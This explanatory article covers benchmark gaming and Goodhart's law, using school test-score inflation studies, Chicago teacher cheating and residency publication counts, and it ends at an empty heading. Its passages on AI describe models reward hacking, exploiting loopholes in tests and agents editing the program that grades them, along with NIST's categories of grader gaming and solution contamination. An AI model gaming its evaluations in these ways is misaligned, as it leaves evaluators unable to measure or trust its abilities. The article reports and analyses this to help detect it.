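# Benchmark gaming: how scores come apart from skill, and which added checks reconnect them

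## How optimising a measure separates it from the skill

Benchmark gaming is raising a test score without a matching rise in the skill the test is meant to measure. In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare and advertise models. The problem is much older than AI. It also occurs with school exams and with almost any statistic that a government turns into a target. In each case, someone wants to know something that is hard to observe, uses a number that usually tracks it, and then gives people a reason to raise that number or optimises software to raise it.

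### Proxy measures and validity

A proxy measure is a quantity that people can observe and use in place of a skill they cannot observe directly, called the target skill. A driving examiner, for example, watches perhaps half an hour of driving and infers how the candidate will drive for years. This usually works well enough. Problems arise under optimisation pressure, which is the effort, selection or training that goes into raising the measure. Some of it also raises the skill, as when a learner driver practises. The rest is gaming, which raises the measure without improving the skill, whether or not anyone intends that. Score inflation is the part of a score, or of a rise in it, that does not reflect the target skill.

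Testing professionals call the link between score and skill validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two other bodies, treat validity as a property of a particular use of the scores, not of the test itself. Evidence that a mathematics score places pupils in the right course next year does not show that the same score is a fair way to judge their teacher. So a test can lose its validity when someone starts to use the scores for something else, even if the questions stay the same.

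AI researchers have borrowed the idea. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. GSM8K, one of the paper's examples, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning by setting school word problems and scoring exact matches with the right answer. Each step from ability to task to score can go wrong. If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the questions will use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and a good score will not predict how a model copes with large numbers. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Readers of the rest had to assume that the scores reflected the ability, even before any gaming.

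### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), a memoir, the economist Charles Goodhart describes working at the Bank of England around 1970, when the Bank found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. A stable relation would let the Bank steer the money supply through interest rates and drop its direct controls on lending, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, which included interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, though critics blamed lax policy. Without the controls, banks competed for deposits by paying more interest, which increased broad money. The relation held up for a narrower measure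 of money. Similar relations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the failure was almost always worst for the measure the central bank had chosen.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked in a footnote that whenever a government relies on an observed statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry written in the first person as Goodhart, attributes the more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It also calls the original remark a throwaway line based on limited observation. The slogan is much stronger than the evidence that prompted it, and some measures remain good measures long after becoming targets.

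Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating public programmes, made the related claim in the 1970s that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. The effect on the activity goes beyond Goodhart's claim. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some that the burglar had probably not committed, which undermined justice as well as the statistic.

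### Four mechanisms

Neither law explains how the link breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism needs nothing except noise. Selecting for a high score also selects for good luck, so a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly. Suppose that score = skill + noise, that skill and noise are independent and normally distributed around 0, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. The expected skill behind a given score is then the score multiplied by skill's share of the total variance:

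expected skill = 3 × 1² / (1² + 1²) = 1.5

for someone who scores 3. Half of that person's lead over the average is, on expectation, luck. With noise of standard deviation 2 the expected skill falls to 0.6, and with noise of 0.5 it rises to 2.4. Nobody has cheated and the ranking is still informative, since a higher score still implies higher expected skill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI, calls this seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can shrink the scores accordingly. Shrinking corrects the estimate for the group. It cannot pick out which of the people who scored 3 were lucky.

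This mild result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. In a simpler case, suppose a fault in the scoring program adds 10 points to one attempt in a thousand. A score of 3 still implies an expected skill of about 1.5, but a score of 10 almost certainly comes from the fault, so picking the top scorer means picking someone whose expected skill is about 0, the average.

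In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the skill no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than the regressional mechanism, because behaviour changes sharply and ordinary cases give no warning.

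The first two mechanisms need only selection, but the causal mechanism arises when someone changes the measure, or one of its causes, in a way that does not involve the skill. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned score, gives long answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

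The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with goals of its own. The standard illustration, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. An adversary can use any of the other three mechanisms on purpose. In the example above, it could search for the scoring fault instead of finding it by chance once in a thousand tries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the adversarial case, saying that the models of 2022 were not capable enough to attempt it, but cautioned that later ones might be. By 2025, evaluators were catching models exploiting loopholes in tests.

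### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding a measure can do harm even when everyone is honest. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they consider a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer sees noisy signals of that effort and can base pay on them. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

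Suppose a learner has 10 hours to prepare for a test. Each hour of study adds 1 to both skill and score, while each hour of practice on the test's format and tricks adds 3 to the score and nothing to skill.

| Use of the 10 hours | Skill | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All study | 10 | 10 |
| Half study, half test practice | 5 | 20 |
| All test practice | 0 | 30 |

A learner who wants only the skill studies for all 10 hours. If a school rewards only the score, the learner moves all 10 hours from study to practice, because each hour moved adds 2 points. The score triples and the skill falls to zero. Evidence of validity gathered before the reward was introduced would not have revealed this risk. If learners had differed in how many hours they had but spent them all studying, each learner's score would have equalled their skill, giving a perfect correlation.

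The size of the reward also matters if the learner cares about skill for its own sake. An hour of practice brings three points' worth of reward, and an hour of study brings one point's worth plus whatever the learner thinks a unit of skill is worth. The learner will therefore study as long as a unit of skill is worth more to them than the reward for two points. Raising the reward may have no effect until it passes that threshold, when the learner switches every hour from study to practice. The switch is abrupt because the example assumes that each hour of an activity brings the same return as the last. If practice stopped raising the score after 4 hours, a learner offered the larger reward would study for the other 6 and finish with a skill of 6 and a score of 18.

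Optimising a measure can also do harm while scores still correlate with skill. An article in Education Next, an American education journal, gives the example of schools that all devote three weeks to test preparation. Differences in their scores would still track differences in achievement, but every school would have wasted three weeks. In the learner example, if everyone spends exactly 3 hours on practice, every score is 9 points above the skill behind it. The scores still rank everyone correctly by skill, but everyone has lost 3 units of it. Checking whether high scorers are still the more able people would not detect this loss.

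Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. In some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when good measures of part of the work exist. An employer can also restrict the competing activity, or split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. The drawback of a fixed wage is that it relies on whatever motives the worker already has. Evaluators can hardly remove the reward from a benchmark whose purpose is to pick winners, which is one reason they add checks.

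### Who or what does the optimising

A learner chooses how to spend their time and knows what the reward is for. With AI benchmarks, the pressure to raise scores can come from four sources.

People and institutions, such as pupils and schools, may change what they do because of the rewards attached to a score. An AI developer can inflate a model's score just by choosing what to train it on, which versions to enter and which results to publish. One way is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in the training data. This can happen by accident, since many benchmarks are on the open web. The training process is also an optimiser. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever earned a reward. If the model earned it through a loophole, it becomes more likely to use that loophole again. Researchers call this reward hacking,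 and it can happen without anyone intending it. A model that can run code or search the web may also find a way to raise its score during the test itself, long after training has finished.

A check against one kind of gaming may do nothing about another. For example, keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but it does little against an agent that can edit the program that marks its work.

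The word "cheating" causes confusion at this last stage, because people normally use it for someone who knowingly breaks a rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, instead defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI sorts cases into solution contamination, in which the model gains access to an answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader (the program, model or person that scores an attempt) without doing the task.

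This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the instructions forbade the move or the model understood that it was unwelcome. NIST gives two reasons for this. An unintended solution can mean that the evaluation no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does, even if the model acted innocently. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. NIST adds that a model's willingness to violate that spirit is an important question for real-world use. The definition requires evaluators to decide what they intend to measure. If an evaluator hasn't decided whether looking things up online is part of the skill, an agent that does so isn't violating the evaluator's intent.

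Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a skill only if earning the score still requires that skill. They measure inflation as the score on a task with a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. A score can mislead even when the agent has no strategy. In one benchmark they audited, an empty submission received full credit.

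### Kinds of verification layer

Shao and colleagues also distinguish scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which provides evidence that the agent earned that credit through the intended skill. A verification layer is any further check that provides such evidence. There are five main kinds, and they detect different problems.

- An audit test is a second test of the same skill that nobody had reason to prepare for. The learner who spent 10 hours on test practice would score 30 on the first test and, if none of the tricks carried over, 0 on the audit.
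- A held-out test keeps the questions or conditions from those taking it until scoring. It defeats memorised answers. It does less against practice on the format, because the hidden questions usually share the format of the public ones.
- Inspection of the outcome means examining the product itself, for example by having an experienced programmer read a piece of software that has passed its automatic tests.
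- Inspection of the process means examining how the result came about. CAISI recommends that evaluators review the transcripts of AI agents' attempts for cheating. Small samples are weak here: if an agent cheats in 1 attempt in 200, a reader who checks 50 attempts at random has only about a 22% chance of seeing a single case.
- Authentication establishes that a claim is true, such as whether a publication on an applicant's list exists and bears the applicant's name. A genuine publication may still be worthless as evidence of skill.

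Each of these checks produces its own result, which people or training processes can then work to raise. Campbell compared two sets of figures from Chicago. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs and money had long depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. An audit test is likewise reliable largely because no reward depends on its result, and it may become unreliable as soon as one does. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but acknowledged that an earlier writer on performance measures had doubted it.

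## School test scores and the audit tests that checked them

During the 1980s many American states and school districts began using achievement tests to judge schools and teachers. They had previously used them mainly to follow pupils' progress. Scores rose in many places within a few years. In 1988 J. J. Cannell reported that almost every state and most districts described themselves as above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Outdated national averages could explain part of this effect. To find out how much of the rise in scores came from learning, researchers gave pupils an audit test in the same subject.

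### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports an audit test in a large, poor urban district that the researchers agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until spring 1986, then switched to a similar one and published each school's median score. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in randomly chosen classrooms across 36 schools.

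The scores are in grade equivalents, in which each 0.1 is a month of schooling. A score of 3.7 is the national median for the seventh month of third grade, when the district tested.

| Spring | Test | Median school in maths |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year of use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year of use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

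According to the district's own figures, maths scores dipped when the test changed and then recovered. On the old test, however, the pupils of 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The old-test median of 3.83 is itself slightly too high, because that test compared pupils with a national sample from seven years earlier than the new test's sample. Against more recent norms, the median on the old test, which was unfamiliar to the pupils, was 3.7. That is average, and six months below the median on the new test, which was well above average. The median school had also scored 3.7 on the new test in 1987, before teachers had got used to it.

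The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test, one of them more than three years lower. Only five scored higher on it, by three months at most. The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had again fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the gap between the two tests ranged from zero to three months, depending on the measure. One reason is that reading scores on the new test had hardly risen since 1987, so there was less of a rise to explain.

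Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that did not count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. Their scores differed from the official results by no more than one month. This suggests that lower effort was not a major problem, although only about 135 pupils took part, and having just sat a similar test could have raised their scores enough to hide some loss of motivation. A change in the district's population was another possible explanation, but the share of minority pupils in the sampled schools had barely changed on average.

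### Texas and the national assessment

Few districts would agree to a study like that. But the United States has a standing audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the country. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the assessment can cover far more of a subject than an ordinary exam. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, and teachers have little reason to prepare for it.

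Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in the RAND paper *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, used NAEP to check the "Texas miracle", a steep rise in scores on the state's own tests. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils in Texas and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national gains. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.15 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and a gain of 0.49 to about the 69th.

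Some of Texas's gains also appeared on NAEP. The state's fourth-grade maths scores on that test rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 from 1992 to 1996, much more than in the country as a whole, though the gains on the state test were larger. In eighth-grade maths, Texas improved only slightly more than the rest of the country.

The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test over four years, which officials celebrated, but widened slightly on NAEP. By 1998 the gap on NAEP was about twice as large as on the state test. Some of the apparent narrowing could have come from a ceiling effect, since the best pupils were getting nearly everything right on the state test and had little room to improve. But a ceiling would also have limited the state test's overall gains, so it cannot explain why they were so large.

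In a smaller study in 1997, the same team gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Averaging over a whole school cancels out much of the luck in individual scores, so correlations between tests normally rise when researchers compare schools instead of pupils. The correlation between the team's own maths and multiple-choice science tests rose from 0.55 to 0.78, but the correlation between the state maths test and the team's maths test fell from 0.46 to 0.02. Uneven preparation would produce this pattern. Pupils in one school get much the same coaching, so their ranking within the school stays much the same, but schools that coach hard overtake schools that don't on the state test. The study covered only 20 schools, which were not chosen to represent Texas, so the evidence is suggestive at best, and Klein and colleagues were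 reluctant to generalise from it.

### How preparation inflates scores without fraud

The multitask model predicts that teachers will shift effort towards whatever the test rewards. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) distinguish two ways this inflates scores, which they call reallocation and coaching.

Reallocation means moving teaching time to the topics that the test covers. Suppose a maths curriculum has ten equally important topics, the test covers five of them, and pupils can answer 60% of questions on any topic. A teacher then takes time from the untested topics, and pupils can now answer 80% of questions on the tested topics but only 40% on the others. The test score rises by 20 percentage points, while knowledge of the whole curriculum stays at 60%. The improvement on the tested topics is real, but those five topics no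 longer represent all ten.

Coaching teaches details of the test that don't matter outside it. Exam questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, because pupils cannot work out square roots by hand. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam therefore told pupils to use the "popular" ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorised them can get the exam question right without knowing what to do with a right triangle whose short sides are 2 and 3, which makes even the result on this single topic misleading.

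Both methods depend on the test being predictable. Texas published its questions after every exam and wrote new ones each year, but the new ones closely resembled the old. Some of that resemblance is deliberate, because test-makers need tests of similar difficulty to compare scores from year to year. It does little harm when people have little reason to exploit it.

### Whether a gap between two tests is inflation

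A gap could have a more innocent explanation. Texas teachers may have concentrated on parts of mathematics that the state curriculum emphasised and NAEP did not, in which case their pupils could have learned a good deal that NAEP missed. Klein and colleagues did not compare the content of the two tests in detail. They argued instead that NAEP reflects a national consensus about what pupils should know, and that reading and maths could hardly be so different in Texas. The argument is reasonable, but they conceded that diverging trends do not prove NAEP right.

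The 1991 study provides a better answer, at least for one district. The researchers wrote an alternative test that matched the content of the district's new test but asked the questions differently, with open-ended items and items that had more than one correct answer. Because such questions are harder for almost anyone, the researchers calibrated the alternative against the official test in two other districts, one with low stakes and one that used a different high-stakes test. After this adjustment, pupils in the original district still scored seven months lower on the alternative in maths and three months lower in reading. Differences in topic can explain little of that gap, because the two tests were meant to cover the same topics.

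Some of the dispute is about what a score is supposed to mean. If a district claimed only that its pupils were good at the questions on one commercial test, its scores would not be inflated. Koretz and colleagues doubted that citizens or policymakers cared about maths in that narrow sense, and newspapers that print the scores don't present them that way. If the test leaves out some topics, someone has to judge whether those topics matter before anyone can say how inflated the score is.

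*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and blames lax test security instead. It also objects that the 1991 study hides the identity of both the district and its tests, which is a real weakness because nobody can repeat the study. But the security explanation fits badly with the results from the parallel form. If teachers had leaked the questions or altered the answer sheets, scores should have dropped sharply when pupils faced new questions from outside researchers, yet they hardly changed. Pupils seem to have learned how to answer that kind of question, and the skill carried over to new questions of the same kind but much less well to another test.

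### Cheating by teachers in Chicago

In other places teachers did falsify results. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt searched every pupil's response to every question in Chicago's elementary schools from 1993 to 2000 for two statistical signs of altered answers.

One was a jump in a class's scores that disappeared a year later, when the same pupils took the test with other teachers. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes from 0 to 1 by how much their pupils gained and calculated

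fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.60 gets only 1.06, and its pattern is closer to what a good teacher might produce. A class that ranks at 0.50 in both years gets 0.5.

The other signal was a suspicious pattern of answers. The method checked for blocks of identical answers that were very unlikely by chance, answers that were unusually alike across the class, and a few questions on which the class agreed far more than on the rest. It also checked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

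Suspicious answers and large score swings can each occur without cheating. Across most classrooms the two were only weakly related, but among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, the share with large swings rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt used the relationship in ordinary classrooms to predict how many in this extreme group would have large swings without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. Depending on where they set the thresholds, they estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests in a year, which they summarise as at least 4–5%.

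"At least" is justified because the method misses many cases of cheating. When the researchers altered real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases. When they scattered the changes across different questions instead of altering a block, it caught about a third, so a careful cheat who knew the method would have a good chance of escaping it. False accusations were much rarer, with the method flagging about 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had honestly raised scores by the same amount.

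Cheating also increased with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probability of cheating on a given test rose from a baseline of 1.1% by 0.43 percentage points after the probation rule and by about 0.65 after the rule on holding pupils back. Cheating did not change significantly in higher-achieving classes, which were unlikely to be affected by either rule.

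*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a retest in spring 2002 for which the school system let the two economists choose the classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original exam, staff from the central accountability office gave pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets. The following year's scores were not yet available, so the economists identified suspect classes by their answer patterns and the current year's gain. For comparison, they added two groups they did not suspect: classes with large gains but ordinary answers, and classes chosen at random. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

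| Classrooms | Number | Gain in reading on official test | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip-off | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Random choice | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

(Some of the classes took only the maths retest, and the figures for the random group combine reading and maths.)

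The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress within a month. Lack of effort can't easily explain this, because staff told all the pupils that the retest would not affect them, yet the unsuspected classes kept nearly all their gains. In maths, the two groups with suspicious answers fell by more than 10 points, compared with 3.3 for the classes with large gains but ordinary answers. Getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a large drop on the retest. Identical blocks of answers predicted much less, though they look incriminating.

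Scores dropped by more than a full grade in 29 classrooms, and the school system investigated. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, later reported that six teachers had lost their jobs and three principals had received reprimands. The budget allowed at most 120 retests in a year, but Jacob and Levitt thought that about 200 classrooms were cheating.

This retest could expose fraud but not coaching. It was another version of the same exam, so a class that had drilled the exam's usual question types would have kept its gains, as pupils did on the parallel form in 1991. The classes that passed were very probably honest, but it would have taken a different test to establish whether their pupils had learned as much mathematics as their scores implied.

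### Audit questions inside the test

Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks too. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year. A second test usually has its own scale, may exclude different pupils, and may be taken less seriously. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which place audit questions inside the high-stakes test itself. Some would cover important material that the test normally omits, to detect reallocation. Others would cover familiar material in an unfamiliar style, to detect coaching. For example, if every ordinary Pythagoras question has a whole-number answer, an audit question could have a decimal answer and allow a calculator. Pupils who do much better on the ordinary questions than on the audit ones have probably learned the test's usual content or style rather than the wider subject.

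New York State was a good place to try this because its eighth-grade maths scores had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as its NAEP scores had over the four years spanning that period, and state officials had publicly called the results misleading. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes three trials there. One added audit questions to a practice run of new exam material, another added up to four to each version of the real exam, and the third used questions on parts of the curriculum that the state had only just begun to test.

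An audit question may simply be harder than an ordinary one, so a difference in scores between them is weak evidence of inflation. The researchers therefore tested whether the difference was larger for pupils whom teachers had most reason to coach, especially those who had just missed the pass mark the year before. It was larger in many of the comparisons, and it was also related to school poverty, but a number of other comparisons found nothing. The trials had so few audit questions per pupil that they could easily have missed real inflation, so the null results don't show that audit questions can't work. They do show that nobody yet had a reliable method for writing them.

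No method of choosing audit questions would work indefinitely. Once the state started testing the neglected parts of its curriculum every year, teachers would have reason to prepare for them, and those questions would gradually stop working as an audit. Self-monitoring assessments therefore need a steady supply of questions that teachers don't expect, much as held-out tests for AI models need fresh questions.

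### Real learning under test-based accountability

Pupils can make real progress even when their scores are inflated. Texas's fourth-grade maths results are one sign of this. Another RAND report from 2000, by David Grissmer and colleagues, found that Texas pupils did better on NAEP than pupils from similar backgrounds in other states. *RAND versus RAND*, in Education Next, discussed the apparent conflict with the study by Klein and colleagues. The findings are compatible because a state's pupils can do well for their backgrounds, and even improve, while the state's own test greatly exaggerates the improvement.

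Other research was divided on whether accountability raises achievement. Jacob and Levitt cited several studies suggesting that it can, and evidence that schools shifted effort away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. They accepted that much of the observed gain was specific to the high-stakes tests. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Student Motivation and Learning* (2003), a report published by the educators' association ASCD, found no increase in learning on four independent measures. In 2010 Koretz and Béguin still considered the net effects uncertain, though they thought a programme could do much more good than harm despite distorted scores.

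In a review of earlier work, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues noted that some studies had found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP, the audit test. One study they cite found a gain of about three-quarters of a standard deviation in a state's fourth-grade reading scores but no gain on NAEP. Gains that did appear on NAEP were not necessarily due to accountability, since scores were also rising nationwide.

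## Publication counts as credentials for medical training posts

Selection committees use publication counts to guess what candidates will do next. The counts add up earlier published work, usually done with other people, and unlike a school mathematics test, they don't require candidates to perform any task. A well-documented example is medical residency in the United States, the hospital training in one specialty that new doctors complete after medical school. The body that allocates residency posts has published figures on applicants' qualifications since 2006.

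### The selection problem and the Step 1 exam

Applicants and training programmes rank each other, and the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) pairs them using an algorithm known as the Match. Some specialties have fewer posts than people who want them. According to NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2026), 1,099 people made dermatology their first choice in 2026, for 602 posts, and 480 chose neurosurgery, for 280. Programme directors want the applicants who will become the best doctors, but nobody will know who they are for years. Directors must judge them by grades that mean different things at different medical schools, letters from referees the applicants chose, and short interviews with the few people they have time to meet.

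For a long time, residency programmes relied heavily on one exam score to choose among applicants. Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination tests basic medical science, and NRMP's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2022) called its score the only qualification available for every applicant during the interview season. A licensing exam needs to separate people who know enough from people who don't, but programmes also used the score to rank thousands of adequate candidates. This gave students a strong reason to organise their early training around the exam.

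For tests taken after 26 January 2022, the exam's sponsors report only a pass or a fail. By the 2024 Match, as NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024) records, only 13.3% of final-year students in its data still reported a numerical score. (These students, and those in the figures below, attend American schools that grant the MD degree. NRMP reports on other applicants separately.)

When programmes lose one measure of their applicants, they still have to rank them, so the remaining measures count for more. Suppose a programme gives 60% of the weight to Step 1, 20% to publications and 20% to letters. If Step 1 is then reported only as pass or fail, and everyone the programme considers has passed, publications and letters each carry half the weight in the ranking. An applicant's next publication then counts for two and a half times as much, even though the programme has not decided that research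 matters more. Students who understand this will put more time into publishing.

Some of the weight could instead move to Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later exam that still has a numerical score. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2026), a commentary on the latest figures, describes Step 2 as still a key determinant of who matches, but says that scores have become compressed as they have risen. NRMP's own figures show both changes. Matched applicants averaged 244.8 with a standard deviation of 14.9 in NRMP's *Charting Outcomes in the Match for U.S. Allopathic Seniors, 2016* (2016), and 250.4 with a standard deviation of 13.2 eight years later. The less candidates' scores differ, the less the exam can separate them, whatever weight a committee gives it. Publication counts vary widely by comparison, and the middle half of applicants who matched in neurosurgery in 2026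 listed between 7 and 20 each.

### The growth in listed entries

Until 2026 NRMP reported abstracts, presentations and publications as a single number. The table gives the mean of that number for applicants who matched in their preferred specialty. The first row comes from *Charting Outcomes in the Match, 2011* (2011), by NRMP and the Association of American Medical Colleges, and the third from NRMP's *Charting Outcomes in the Match* (2020).

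| Match year | Dermatology | Neurosurgery | Plastic surgery | Family medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| 2016 | 11.7 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | 19.0 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
| 2022 | 20.9 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 27.7 | 37.4 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

The rise clearly began before the change to Step 1. By 2020 the counts in all three competitive specialties had more than doubled, and in neurosurgery they had tripled. Counts also rose in family medicine, which has more posts than applicants, but from a very low base.

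It is harder to tell whether the change to Step 1 accelerated the rise. In neurosurgery, the mean grew by about 1.8 entries a year from 2011 to 2020 and by about 6 a year from 2022 to 2024. In dermatology, growth increased from 1.3 entries a year to 3.4 over the same periods. This is consistent with weight moving from the exam to the count. But plastic surgery grew fastest between 2020 and 2022, when most applicants still had a numerical score. Some students may have prepared for the change after the exam's sponsors announced it in early 2020, and the pandemic disrupted clinical training and conferences at about the same time. The figures also aren't fully comparable across years, because only 73.9% of students reported this information in 2022, against 85.9% in 2024, and the 2011 figures come from a different source.

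The rise did little for applicants as a group. In 2024, applicants who failed to match in neurosurgery listed an average of 31.8 entries, more than successful applicants did in 2022. The unmatched group had fewer than 100 people, so a few very long lists could have raised the mean. The number of posts depends on hospitals and funding, not on how much students publish. If every applicant doubles their list, they all spend more time on it and their ranking stays the same.

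### What the count contains

The single number combined peer-reviewed articles, abstracts, conference posters and invited talks. A student could get four entries from one project by publishing an abstract, showing a poster at the medical school's research day, giving a talk at a national meeting and publishing an article. Another student who spent the same time on one demanding study might have only one entry.

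In 2026 NRMP split the number into three. The means for matched applicants were:

| Specialty | Abstracts | Presentations | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 5.9 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Neurosurgery | 13.3 | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Plastic surgery | 12.3 | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| Family medicine | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

In plastic surgery, publications make up about a quarter of the total, and presentations, which include posters at a school's own research day, make up about half. The sum of the three numbers isn't comparable with the figures in the earlier table, because applicants now answer three questions with new definitions instead of one. The split makes long lists easier to interpret, but "publications" still covers anything from a large trial to a case report, which may describe a single patient.

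### What the count predicts

In almost every specialty, applicants who match list more entries than those who don't. In dermatology in 2024, matched applicants averaged 27.7 entries and unmatched applicants 19.0. Across all specialties combined, unmatched applicants have the higher average, 11.0 compared with 10.0, because rejections are concentrated in the specialties where everybody has a long list.

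Neither comparison shows that the publication count measures a skill. If directors like long lists, applicants with long lists will match more often even if they make no better doctors. NRMP tells students that they can match without any publications. Its data end at the Match, so they don't cover how anyone performed afterwards.

Following successful applicants into their residencies would help, but the results could easily mislead. If a programme admits anyone whose combined clinical promise and research record clear a bar, the residents with thin research records will be those with unusual clinical promise. Publications will then seem to go with worse clinical work among residents, even if the two were unrelated among applicants. A weak or negative correlation inside a programme is therefore poor evidence that publication counts were useless for selecting applicants.

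An applicant's publication count is most plausible as a predictor of later research, because writing papers is much the same activity for a student as for a doctor. A department that wants to train researchers has good reason to consider it. There is much less reason to expect it to predict how well someone will examine a patient or operate.

Counts also have advantages over the alternatives. A director can compare hundreds of applicants in an afternoon, and two readers will get the same number from the same list, though they may disagree about the same reference letter. An overall impression can easily reflect favouritism or prejudice about a name or an accent. But even an unbiased count rewards applicants who had more opportunity to publish. In 2024, 46% of those who matched in neurosurgery came from the 40 medical schools with the most federal research funding, compared with about 31%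 of matched applicants overall. Students at those schools have more laboratories to join, and only some students can afford to take a year out for research.

### Authentication and its limits

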